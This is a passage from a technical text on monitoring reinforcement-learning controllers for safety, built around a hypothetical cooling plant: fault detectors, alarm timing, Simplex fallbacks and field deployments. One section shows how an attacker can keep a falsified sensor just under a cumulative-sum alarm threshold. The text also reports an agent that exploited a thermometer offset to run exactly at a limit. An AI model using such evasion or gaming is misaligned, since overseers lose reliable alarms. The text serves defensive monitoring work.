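ReAP had the highest score for every policy, largely because it raises alarms early, but FIPER was more accurate with OpenVLA and π0.5. When Liu and colleagues gave ReAP's prediction network planned movements from a different run, its score on OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618, which suggests that the predicted consequences matter. In tests on a real robot, ReAP scored highest on the plate-stacking and cube-picking tasks, while SAFE-MLP scored slightly higher on cloth folding. The prediction adds only about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needs.

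The false alarm rates would be a serious problem for a system that seldom fails. ReAP's published scores imply that it detected about 81% of OpenVLA's failed runs and raised a false alarm on about 27% of its successful ones, averaged over five threshold settings. The simulated policies failed on 20% to 52% of their runs. If OpenVLA failed only once in 10,000 runs, with the same detection and false alarm rates, about one alarm in 3,400 would come from a failed run.

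### Task failure and constraint violation

ReAP's labels record whether the robot completed its task, not whether it broke a safety limit. A run would count as a success if the robot folded a cloth perfectly, even if it knocked over a glass on the way. If the robot failed to fold the cloth, the run would count as a failure, though it would usually have harmed nobody.

SMARLA's version of cart-pole separates task failure from safety violations. If the pole falls over, the agent has failed at its task and the episode ends, but only leaving the track counts as a violation. A detector trained to treat every early ending as a violation might mostly learn to predict falling poles, if those were more common.

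At the cooling plant, the two labels could even conflict. If success means saving energy, a day when a fault lets the water run warm may count as one of the year's best. A detector trained on successes and failures would learn to treat such days as normal, and thresholds set from successful runs would include them. To use ReAP's method for safety, the plant's owner would have to relabel every run by whether it broke a limit, which would bring back the shortage of examples.

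## Detecting faulty sensors and unfamiliar conditions

Suppose the hypothetical plant's thermometer reads 0.5 degrees too low. When the water is at 8.4 degrees, above the limit of 8, the log shows 7.9 and no violation. If the reward includes a penalty for warm water, the agent doesn't incur it. The violation alarm, the margin forecast and the agent's own checks on its actions all use the same wrong number, and any other monitor that relies on this thermometer would miss the violation too. The operators can find the fault only by comparing the reading with other evidence.

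### How a sensor error changes the plant

A wrong reading also changes what the agent does. Because the water seems colder than it is, the agent chills it less until the reading returns to its usual level. The water is then half a degree warmer. If the margin averaged 3.72 degrees before the fault, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the true margin now averages 3.22. The water exceeds its limit about once in 1,560 steps, or every 5.4 days, while the log still shows a violation only every 35 days. The reward also rises because the plant uses less electricity.

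A thermometer that reads too high is less dangerous and easier to notice. The agent overcools the water, which wastes electricity and lowers the reward.

Sensor errors do less harm in some systems. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated the ventilation of 20 building zones whose carbon dioxide sensors became less accurate over time. The controller was a simple rule that increased ventilation above 1,000 parts per million, not a learned policy. Its decisions differed from those of a controller given the true levels 2.6% of the time, and 7.0% of the time when the sensors drifted eight times as fast. Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed in either case.

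This result offers little reassurance about the plant. The simulated sensors were as likely to drift up as down, so their errors could cancel out in the averages. The extra ventilation also made little difference even with perfect readings, reducing the share of time that carbon dioxide was above the threshold from 48% with no control to 41%.

### Drift, freezing, missing readings and delay

A constant error, like the half degree above, is called a *bias*, and an error that grows slowly is called *drift*. A thermometer whose error grows by 0.01 degrees a day takes 50 days to become half a degree wrong, and the change from one day to the next is too small to notice.

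A *frozen* sensor keeps repeating its last reading. If the thermometer freezes at 5 degrees on a cool morning, the agent won't respond when the afternoon turns hot, and the log will show a steady margin of 3 degrees. But freezing is easy to detect in a noisy signal. If the readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees and the log rounds them to the nearest tenth, eight identical readings in a row should occur by chance only about once every two years. An alarm triggered by eight identical readings would detect a frozen thermometer in 40 minutes.

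*Dropout* is the loss of readings, and its effect depends on what the software puts in their place. If the software repeats the last valid reading, the sensor appears frozen. If it enters a zero, the water seems to be at 0 degrees, which is 8 degrees inside its limit.

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, measured the harm such zeros can cause. Their simulated agent controlled the traffic lights at one junction, and both its observations and its reward came from measured queue lengths. A failed sensor reported a queue of zero, so a crowded lane looked empty. With working sensors, the average travel time was 202 seconds. In the worst test, whole groups of sensors failed about a sixth of the time, for 200 steps on average. Travel time rose to 437 seconds, although the agent had experienced these failures in training, compared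 with 341 seconds for lights on a fixed timetable. Randomly switching off parts of the agent's neural network during training reduced travel time to 281 seconds. The harm was visible because the simulator measured travel time separately from the queues.

For some policies, a missing reading is worse than a frozen one. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested robots whose cameras failed after the robots had gripped an object. One policy, which received no readings from the robot's joints, dropped the object more often when the image went black than when it froze, by 36 percentage points. For the two policies with joint readings, the difference could have been due to chance. A monitor can easily detect a black image, though it may miss a frozen image of an ordinary scene. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that few studies have focused mainly on sensor dropout.

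A *delayed* sensor gives correct values late. If the readings arrive 30 minutes (six steps) late and the water warms by 0.1 degrees per step, the thermometer reads 0.6 degrees too low. It reads too high while the water cools, so its average error is close to zero and a check on the average would miss the delay.

### Comparing two thermometers

Suppose the plant has a second thermometer beside the first, and each has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the actual water temperature, so heatwaves and changes in demand don't affect the difference. The difference has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28 degrees.

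A bias of 0.5 degrees in one thermometer shifts the difference by 1.77 standard deviations, which provides 1.77²/2, or 1.56 nats of information per step. With a cumulative-sum test set to one false alarm a year, the first-order delay is

11.56 / 1.56 ≈ 7.4 steps

so the alarm sounds after about 8 steps, or 40 minutes. Testing for a bias in either direction adds only about half a step. The delay would be longer if the errors persisted from one step to the next, for example because the sun heats one of the thermometers every afternoon.

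The same test can find slow drift. If one thermometer's reading falls by an extra 0.01 degrees each day, the alarm typically sounds after about two weeks, when the reading is only about 0.15 degrees too low. But two thermometers rarely agree exactly even when both work properly, so the operators have to subtract the normal difference between the readings first. If they recalculate that difference every day, they will subtract the drift along with it, and the test will almost never detect the fault.

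The operators can't tell from the alarm which thermometer is wrong. With three thermometers, they can use the middle reading, which changes by only about 0.1 degrees if one thermometer reads half a degree too low.

### Checking a reading against a physical model

A plant with only one thermometer can compare it with a calculated temperature. The difference between a reading and its predicted value is called a *residual*. For water leaving a chiller, the prediction is

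return temperature − cooling power / (flow × heat capacity)

Suppose water returns from the building at 14.0 degrees and flows at 100 kilograms per second, and the chiller is estimated from its electricity use to provide 2,352 kilowatts of cooling. Cooling that flow by one degree takes about 420 kilowatts, so the chiller should cool the water by 5.6 degrees, to 8.4. The thermometer reads 7.9, so the residual is −0.5 degrees.

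The prediction is usually less precise than a second thermometer. If the residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the same bias provides 0.5 nats per step, and the delay rises from 40 minutes to just under 2 hours.

A large residual can also come from any other instrument in the formula. If the flow meter reads 10% too high, the predicted temperature is 8.9 instead of 8.4, so an accurate thermometer also has a residual of −0.5. A worn chiller would push the residual the other way, because it delivers less cooling than its electricity use implies. Engineers can narrow down the cause by calculating residuals from different sets of instruments. For example, if a second estimate of the flow, based on the pump's power, also disagrees with the flow meter, the meter is probably faulty.

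### Faults that affect both sensors

Two thermometers can agree and both be wrong. They may come from the same faulty batch, or a technician may have calibrated both against the same inaccurate instrument. Suppose each thermometer is faulty 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, both are faulty at once only 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the faults affect both thermometers, both are faulty about 0.1% of the time, ten times as often. The second thermometer should therefore be of a different make, with a separate power supply and calibration.

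Deliberate falsification is harder to detect than an ordinary fault because the person responsible can take the test into account. Suppose an attacker can see both thermometers' readings and alter one of them. A cumulative-sum test tuned for a bias of 0.5 degrees adds

6.25 × (difference − 0.25)

to its total at each step. If the attacker keeps the difference at 0.24 degrees, every score is slightly negative, the total stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. The attacker could also make a single reading 2 degrees too low, because that would raise the total from zero to only about 10.9, just below the threshold of 11.56.

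The test still limits the damage. The operators could run the plant to a limit of 7.75 degrees, which leaves room for a hidden error of 0.25. They could also add a test tuned for a bias of 0.1 degrees, which would reduce the error an attacker could maintain this way to 0.05, but it would take about 15 hours to detect an ordinary bias of 0.1. Real thermometers have random errors, so a difference of exactly 0.24 at every step is suspicious, and the attacker would have to imitate those errors too.

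Someone who controls both thermometers can make their readings agree. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, fed recorded normal readings to a monitoring system while it interfered with uranium centrifuges in Iran. The best protection against such tampering is an instrument with no connection to the plant's network, such as a hand-held thermometer that somebody reads every week.

### Learning what normal looks like

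A monitor can look for *distribution shift*, a difference between present conditions and those in the reference data, instead of checking individual instruments. The shift may come from a faulty sensor, a worn machine or new weather. Most detectors rely on one of three signals.

Some detectors estimate the *density* of normal observations, or how common each combination of readings was in the reference data. The score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the density at the current readings x, so rare combinations score highly. Such a detector would easily catch a reading of 30 degrees. But 7.9 is a normal reading on a hot afternoon, so the detector would miss the error if the water were really at 8.4.

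Other methods use the *prediction error* of a learned model. The best-known example, PEDM, trains several neural networks to predict the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. It samples several predictions from each network and measures the distance from the actual observation to the nearest prediction. This can reveal a pump that no longer responds to commands. A constant bias, such as a sensor reading half a degree too low, is much harder to detect this way because it shifts the readings before and after each action equally, so the change between them looks normal.

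The remaining detectors calculate *summary statistics*, such as the average and variance, over a window of recent steps. A frozen sensor is easy to detect because its readings have zero variance.

### Nine faults on a simulated lunar lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft on the Moon. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps. They then tested each of nine faults on 20 episodes, introducing the fault a third of the way through each episode.

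The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a faulty step gets a higher score than a normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The next column gives the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delays are measured with a separate threshold, set in advance from normal data. A delay of 334 steps means the alarm never sounded.

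| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps with an alarm | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Missing readings, replaced by zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
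| Stuck engine control | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Stronger response to every action | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| The same, growing gradually | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Stronger response to one action only | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The detectors easily found faults that produced unusual readings, but delayed readings were hard to detect because each value was ordinary. Prediction error was slow to detect changes partly because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. Window statistics detected the stronger response to every action after only 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.899.

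The benchmark doesn't include a plain bias in one sensor or a frozen sensor. The sudden shift is the closest to a bias, but it affects every reading at once and also makes them more variable. Mittag and colleagues added the sensor faults to the recordings after each flight, so the agent never reacted to the false readings. At the plant, the agent's reaction brings a biased reading back to its normal level, which hides the fault.

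Such scores can be misleading. One detector, which looks for changes in how quickly similar paths diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 when the researchers compared the steps after a fault with those before it. But the detector's output also rose late in normal flights. When the researchers compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight, the AUROC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Seasonal changes could similarly mislead a plant owner who tests a detector by comparing July with January.

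### A detector with two statistics

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, propose a detector that needs only two numbers for each sensor over the last ten steps. The first is the average reading. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

s × exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and each earlier one, and s and σ are constants. For each sensor, a set of decision trees turns these numbers into a score for how unusual they are, and DEEDEE averages the scores over all the sensors. A frozen sensor would give d = 0 at every step, so this measure would stay at its maximum.

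DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER, an earlier detector that calculates 794 statistics for each sensor. With noisy readings on the pole-balancing task, DEEDEE had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96, while PEDM had 0.51 to 0.62. The paper's table shows that DEEDEE did worse than PEDM in one of the 12 tests with noisy readings, on a robot arm (0.82 compared with 0.87), although the paper's text describes DEEDEE as better in all 12.

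PEDM was far better than DEEDEE at detecting severe faults in that arm's movements. Its AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 for four of the five fault types, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE. DEEDEE doesn't use the agent's actions, so it can't detect that the arm has moved differently from what the agent commanded.

Averaging over sensors also weakens the evidence when only one is faulty. Suppose the plant compares each of its 50 sensors with a physical model, and a bias in one sensor shifts its residual by 1.77 standard deviations. If the residuals are independent, their average shifts by 0.25 of its own standard deviations, and a cumulative-sum test on the average takes about 31 hours to find the fault. Testing each sensor separately requires a higher threshold to keep the total at one false alarm a year, but finds the fault in about 50 minutes.

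### Predicting forwards and backwards

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, went on to test 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each. Their new detector, ACTI, uses two neural networks. One predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the other works backwards from the next observation to the current one. At each step, ACTI calculates

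log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

where s_t is the observation, a_t is the action, and q_f and q_r are the probability densities from the forward and backward networks. It then measures how many standard deviations this is from the normal value at that point in an episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The table gives averages over the four faults that were suitable for all six tasks: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck control.

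| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps with an alarm, at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 |
| Window statistics | 0.898 | 22% | 39 |
| CUSUM on the readings | 0.740 | 51% | 183 |
| Density | 0.715 | 61% | 47 |

ACTI's biggest advantage was on the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. A version without the backward network, using only the forward one, had a similar AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Averaging over 20 steps helped much more than the backward network did. It raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 on faults of medium strength but delayed the alarm by about four steps.

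ACTI also detected delayed readings poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.68 on both tasks where delays were tested. On one task, no detector scored above 0.65 when the fault changed the response to a single action. None of the 15 detectors uses the reward, so they would miss a faulty energy meter at the plant unless the meter's readings were also among the agent's observations.

### False alarms over a year

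The delays in the ACTI tests were measured at thresholds that nearly all the detectors crossed on about 5% of normal steps. At the plant, that rate would give false alarms on about 14 steps a day, or more than 5,000 a year. The two-thermometer test allows only one false alarm a year, so its 8-step delay is not comparable with an 11-step delay in the ACTI tests.

The plant's owner could feed a detector's scores into a cumulative-sum test instead of raising an alarm on single steps. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, and a fault raises their average without changing their spread. An AUROC of 0.697 then corresponds to a rise of 0.73 standard deviations, which gives the test an average of 0.27 nats of evidence per step. At a rate of one false alarm a year, the test would detect delayed readings in about 43 steps, or 3.6 hours. Real scores are correlated, especially after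 averaging over 20 steps, so the true delay would be longer. Even so, a detector that does poorly in a 500-step lunar landing may be useful in a plant that runs all year.

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter limit on false alarms than the 5% of steps above. Its detector learns a humanoid robot's normal readings from simulation, then applies a separate threshold to each reading and another to the average. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of simulated episodes, it detected about 72% of faults, while the best rival detected 38%. On a real robot, it detected 89% of the faults in a test of 78 runs. Only 15 of those runs were normal, which is too few to confirm a low false-alarm rate. Even a detector that raised no false alarms in 15 runs could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 18%.

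For the real robot, Munn and colleagues set the thresholds from three one-minute runs that they had confirmed were normal. This lets the detector ignore constant differences between the simulation and the robot, but it would also ignore any sensor bias already present in those runs. Likewise, if the plant's thermometer was half a degree out when the operators collected the reference data, a detector trained on that data would treat the error as normal. The operators should check every important sensor before collecting the data.

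### Unfamiliar conditions and unsafe ones

An unfamiliar condition may be harmless. Suppose the plant has one year of reference data and nothing about the plant changes. Each of its 50 sensors then has an even chance of exceeding its first-year maximum in the second year, so about 25 of them would. If every new maximum triggered an alarm, engineers would have to investigate readings caused by ordinary weather.

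A policy may also cope with a real fault. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, trained an agent to steer a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters. The agent received no information about which thrusters had failed. It still reached its target in every run with one failed thruster, but in only 70% of runs with four. An alarm at the first failure would have correctly reported a fault that posed no immediate danger. It would still have been useful, because the fault did not show in the robot's success rate and each further failure left less room to compensate.

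Violations can also happen in familiar conditions. If the healthy plant overheats only on hot afternoons, the reference data already include such afternoons and their violations, so a detector trained on those data will classify the next one as normal. Similarly, a detector that looked only for unusual scenes would probably not have raised an alarm when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, because the cars encountered them every day.

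## Acting on alarms and testing the monitoring

An alarm prevents a violation only if a response follows in time and works. Operators therefore have to plan the response together with the alarm, including how long the response takes, who or what carries it out, and how often false alarms will trigger it. They also have to test the whole process, from monitor to response, because a broken monitor can raise no alarms, just like a working monitor when the system is running safely.

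### How much time a response needs

To prevent a violation, a monitored system has to meet this condition:

detection time + decision time + response time < time left before the violation

Suppose a fault starts to warm the water at the hypothetical plant by 0.1 degrees per five-minute step when the margin is 1.0 degree. The water will reach its limit in ten steps, or 50 minutes. The monitor takes 20 minutes to raise an alarm, the operator takes 15 to read it and decide what to do, and the extra cooling takes 20 to stop the rise. The warming therefore stops after 55 minutes, five minutes too late, even though the alarm sounded 30 minutes before the violation.

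These times should be pessimistic. If the operator usually answers in 15 minutes but takes 40 at night, the plant has to meet the condition with a 40-minute response.

The owner can make the alarm more sensitive, automate the response or run the plant with a wider margin. Each remedy reduces the reward somewhat. If every alarm switches the plant to its old controller for four hours, the plant loses the agent's saving of 20 kilowatt-hours per step, or 960 kilowatt-hours per alarm.

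- **A more sensitive alarm.** With a reading every five minutes, detection has to fall from 20 minutes to 10. By the first-order formula for the cumulative-sum test, halving the delay means taking the square root of the number of steps between false alarms. One false alarm a year becomes one every 27 hours, and the handovers use up about 13% of the saving. The formula is crude for such short delays, but the cost is clearly high.
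- **An automatic response.** Removing the operator's 15 minutes brings the total down to 40. At one false alarm a year, the lost saving is under 0.05%.
- **A wider margin.** Running the water 0.2 degrees colder gives the plant 60 minutes. If the plant uses 180 kilowatt-hours per step and each extra degree of cooling adds 3%, this costs about 5% of the saving, all year round.

Automation is by far the easiest remedy, provided the plant has a trustworthy fallback to switch to. It may be the only remedy in faster systems, such as the robot arm that Cao and colleagues monitored, where the median warning time was 2.6 seconds.

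### From a log entry to a full stop

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, complain that most machine learning monitoring raises an alarm without specifying how to respond. The plant's operators can avoid this problem by choosing a response to each alarm in advance.

| Response | When the plant might use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Record outdoor temperature, all margins normal | An engineer's time |
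| Restrict the agent's actions | Margin shrinking slowly | Part of the energy saving |
| Switch to the old controller | Violation alarm, or two thermometers that disagree | The whole saving until the agent returns |
| Stop the chiller | Water flow near the level at which the tubes could freeze | Cooling for the building |

Stopping the chillers is not always the safest response. It protects a chiller whose tubes might freeze, but if a hospital's chilled water is too warm, it would make the problem worse. The owner therefore needs a separate list of responses for each constraint.

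*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor that automatically chooses the response for a robot working beside people. The distance between person and robot sets a risk level of safe, warning or danger. Too much speed or force can raise the level, and an emergency signal raises it to the maximum. The monitor rules out responses that are too mild for the level, then picks the mildest one left. At the warning level, for example, the robot may slow down but may not continue as before. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, and proved that it never lets the robot carry on in an unsafe state and never intervenes more than the rules require. The proofs don't cover the sensors or the choice of distance thresholds.

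One way to restrict an agent is to make small corrections to its actions. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) describes a learned module that checks each action before a simulated robot executes it. The module accepts low-risk actions, adjusts those of moderate risk, and hands control to a recovery policy when a collision seems likely. On a reaching task, this reduced the share of runs with a collision from 70% to zero, and the arm still reached its target every time. In the larger of two mazes, the share fell only from 65% to 41%. A learned guardrail can evidently prevent many accidents, but it still needs a more dependable fallback.

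Restrictions can also slow down a rescue. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning controller for a hotel's cooling valves. The controller can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so opening one from 20% to 100% takes 40 minutes. A fallback controller under the same restriction might fail the time condition.

### The Simplex arrangement

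The usual way to organise a fallback is the *Simplex architecture*, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. At the plant, these would be the agent, the old rule-based controller, and the monitors with their switching rules. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering operations, attributes the architecture to Sha (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system runs.

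The safety argument then depends on the old controller and the decision module, so nobody has to prove anything about the learned policy. The old controller can waste electricity as long as it stays within the limits.

The decision module must switch to the old controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose the water is warming by 0.1 degrees per step and the old controller takes 20 minutes, or four steps, to stop it. The water warms by another 0.4 degrees in that time, and by up to 0.1 more before the next reading reveals the problem, so the module must switch before the margin falls below 0.5 degrees. If the water warms twice as fast, the module must switch before the margin falls below 1.0 degrees. The threshold should therefore depend on the rate of warming.

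A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a loose estimate of this region limits the learned controller's freedom. Their system calculates the region for current conditions and chooses among several fallback controllers. It kept a path-following robot safe when they injected faults.

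The fallback must also work without the part that failed. If the plant's thermometer reads half a degree too low, the old controller will keep the water half a degree too warm, just as the agent did. Switching to it would lose the energy saving without correcting the temperature. After a thermometer alarm, the old controller should use a different thermometer or fixed settings that are safe without one, such as normal pump speeds and a low chiller temperature.

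The same applies to shared software, networks and power supplies. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate components share the same design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the number of faults they have in common. *GURU* cites a similar lesson from nuclear plants, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. A second copy of the learned policy would have the same faults as the first, so it can't serve as a fallback.

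Finally, the plant needs a rule for returning control to the agent. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lets the learned controller return once the system is safe and stable. If the plant used the same threshold in both directions, control could pass back and forth every few minutes. Ali and colleagues avoid this by using two thresholds. Their agent can take control after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 40%, and it loses control if the measured rate reaches 60%. These rates would be far too high for a safety limit but are more reasonable for comfort limits, which the existing controls broke 57% of the time in a simulation of one unit. After a sensor fault, a person should approve the return, because a period without alarms is not evidence that the sensor has been repaired.

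### Dividing up the false alarms

Operators learn from experience how much attention an alarm deserves. In experiments, many people respond to alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. This is a serious problem for rare violations, because most alarms about them are false.

Suppose one monitor detects 90% of faults, but only 10% of its alarms are true. Another detects 60% of faults, and half of its alarms are true. Operators who respond to alarms only as often as the alarms are true would respond to 9% of all faults with the first monitor and 30% with the second, so the less sensitive monitor would be more useful.

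The owner should decide how many false alarms the operators can investigate properly in total, then divide that number among the monitors. If 50 monitors are each allowed one false alarm a year, the operators will get almost one a week. Keeping the total at one a year requires each monitor to average 50 years between false alarms. For a cumulative-sum test, this raises the threshold by log 50, or about 3.9. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) confirms that limiting each monitor's false alarms approximately limits the total.

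Splitting the allowed false alarms equally among the tests is usually good enough. Suppose the owner accepts 12 false alarms a year from the tests on the reward, the temperature margin and the difference between two thermometers, which provide 0.125, 0.198 and 1.56 nats of evidence per step respectively. To minimise the sum of the three delays, each test's share should be proportional to 1 divided by its evidence per step. The reward test then gets about seven false alarms a year, the margin test four or five, and the thermometer test one every two years. With four each, the reward alarm takes nearly seven hours. The unequal split makes it 22 minutes faster and the thermometer alarm 6 minutes slower. The gain is small because each test's delay changes only with the logarithm of its share.

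The total number of false alarms matters much more, and only alarms that require a response need to be counted. A heatwave may also set off several monitors at once. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they arrive together, so the operators should see them as one incident.

A company with many plants could instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of its alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* recommends this measure for large systems. If a company has 400 real faults a year across its plants, its engineers may tolerate 100 false alarms because four out of five alarms are still true. At a single plant with four real faults a year, 100 false alarms would make nearly every alarm false.

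### How Luo and colleagues ran two real plants

The cooling agent that Luo and colleagues tested had several layers of protection, including 24 limits on sensor readings and 59 limits on its own actions. The action limits were easy to guarantee because the software never proposed a combination of settings that broke one.

The agent used predictions to keep readings within their limits. Every five minutes, it generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the most extreme value of each limited reading over the next 15 minutes. The agent discarded a combination if the networks' average prediction for a reading, plus one standard deviation across the networks, went past a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty, but 5% of the time it tried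 another promising one to learn more. The building's own control system then ran its safety checks and could change the settings again.

One standard deviation is a small margin. If the standard deviation measured the prediction error accurately and the errors were normally distributed, an action just inside the limit would still have a 16% chance of violating it.

A 15-minute forecast was also too short for some decisions. The chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the agent needed to predict whether the others could handle the load for that long. Luo and colleagues therefore used hand-written rules instead of the learned model to choose how many chillers to run.

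The team retrained the model every day. Early versions predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not account for the agent's actions, because the old controller had rarely varied its settings and the data contained little evidence of what those settings did. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this problem, so the team wrote tests that changed one setting, such as a chiller's temperature by 0.5°F, and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. The average score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

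The old controller ran by default, and a human operator had to switch the agent on. Control returned to the old controller automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the agent off if its recommendations looked wrong, and Trane then had to switch it back on manually. The team discovered some data faults only when it saw that control had returned to the old controller.

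The agent saved energy at both sites. In the experiment for which Luo and colleagues plot the constraints, it stayed within the limits on readings about as often as the old controller did. Both controllers broke some limits because these were too tight, and the engineers later relaxed them. The comparison suggests that the agent was not much worse than the controller it replaced, but the plot shows averages over the whole experiment, so it may not show long or severe violations.

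One of the agent's improvements may have hidden a violation. The supply water could be no warmer than 45°F (7.2°C), as measured by a main thermometer. The chillers' own thermometers read 2°F higher, so the agent learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which made the main thermometer read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a saving, which it is if the main thermometer was right. But if it read 2°F too low, the water was above the limit and the log showed no violation. Setting the chillers to 45°F would have kept the water within the limit in either case.

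### Deployments since 2025

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind algorithm development, but two recent projects report their problems in useful detail.

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, let an agent control the heating of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. Adjusted for outdoor temperature, energy use was 20.9% lower than under the ordinary thermostat (95% confidence interval about 3% to 38%). But the house averaged 18.3 °C under the agent and 19.9 °C under the thermostat, and adjusting for indoor temperature as well reduced the saving to 8%. More than half of the apparent saving therefore came from keeping the house colder, which a monitor on energy use would have recorded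 as success.

The occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the temperature dropped while the agent was still adapting. At the time of the other two, the house was at 18 degrees, the temperature the occupants had said they wanted at that time of day. A violation log would have shown nothing wrong either time, because the stated limit did not match what the occupants could tolerate.

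A fixed rule prevented the agent from setting the thermostat below 17 degrees. Faults in sensors and outside software interrupted the experiment five times, for about seven days in total. A lost command is harder to notice, because the log may contain a setting that the thermostat never received. An agent that keeps learning would then attribute what happened next to the wrong setting. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

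Ali and colleagues have been more cautious. Since 19 September 2026, their agent has run in *shadow mode* on 104 cooling units in a hotel, recording its recommendations without carrying them out. Shadow mode can't show whether the agent would cause violations, but it has already revealed differences from the training data. For example, the fans in one type of unit were off in 23% of readings but always on in the training data. The energy results won't be available until a meter is repaired.

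### Testing with injected faults and old incidents

*Fault injection* means introducing a fault on purpose and measuring how long the alarm takes to go off. On a running plant, it is safest to change only the copy of the readings that goes to the monitor. But this leaves out the agent's reaction, which can hide a biased thermometer, so a full test has to give the agent the false reading too. Engineers can run a full test in a simulator, or on a mild day with an independent thermometer and somebody ready to end the test. An unannounced test alarm at night would also measure how quickly the operators respond.

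The number of tests needed comes from the same formula as the length of a run without violations. If the monitor detects all 59 of 59 injected faults, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of the same type and size. The result doesn't apply to other faults, so detecting 59 thermometer errors of half a degree is no evidence that the monitor would detect a frozen flow meter.

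An alarm that comes too late to act on should count as a miss. Suppose engineers inject 60 faults and the monitor detects 57, but only 45 of the alarms leave enough time to respond. The detection rate is 95%, but acting on the alarms could have prevented only 75% of the violations.

False alarms are harder to test because they should be rare. Showing that a monitor raises no more than one a year takes about three years of normal operation without any. Replaying old records can cover those years quickly. Ali and colleagues, for example, replayed 60 days of data in two and a half days on the hotel's own control computer. The false alarm rate should be given per operating hour, because a rate per step or episode depends on how long the designers made each one. One false alarm a year is about 0.0001 per hour.

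Engineers can also replay data from the hours before past violations and near misses through the monitor. The monitor must receive only the data that had arrived by each moment, without later corrections or laboratory results. Engineers should reserve some incidents for testing rather than use them all to tune the monitor. A replay shows when the alarm would have sounded, but not whether the response would have worked, because the recorded temperatures reflect what the operators did at the time.

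Tests should run on the same software as the live plant. Ali and colleagues do this, and their tests caught a fault in which 78 of the 104 units reported that the agent was in control when the software was sending no commands.

The fallback needs testing too. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the old controller, so they knew the old controller still worked. A plant that runs its agent every day could test the old controller by switching to it for an hour each month, and would lose about 0.14% of the annual saving.

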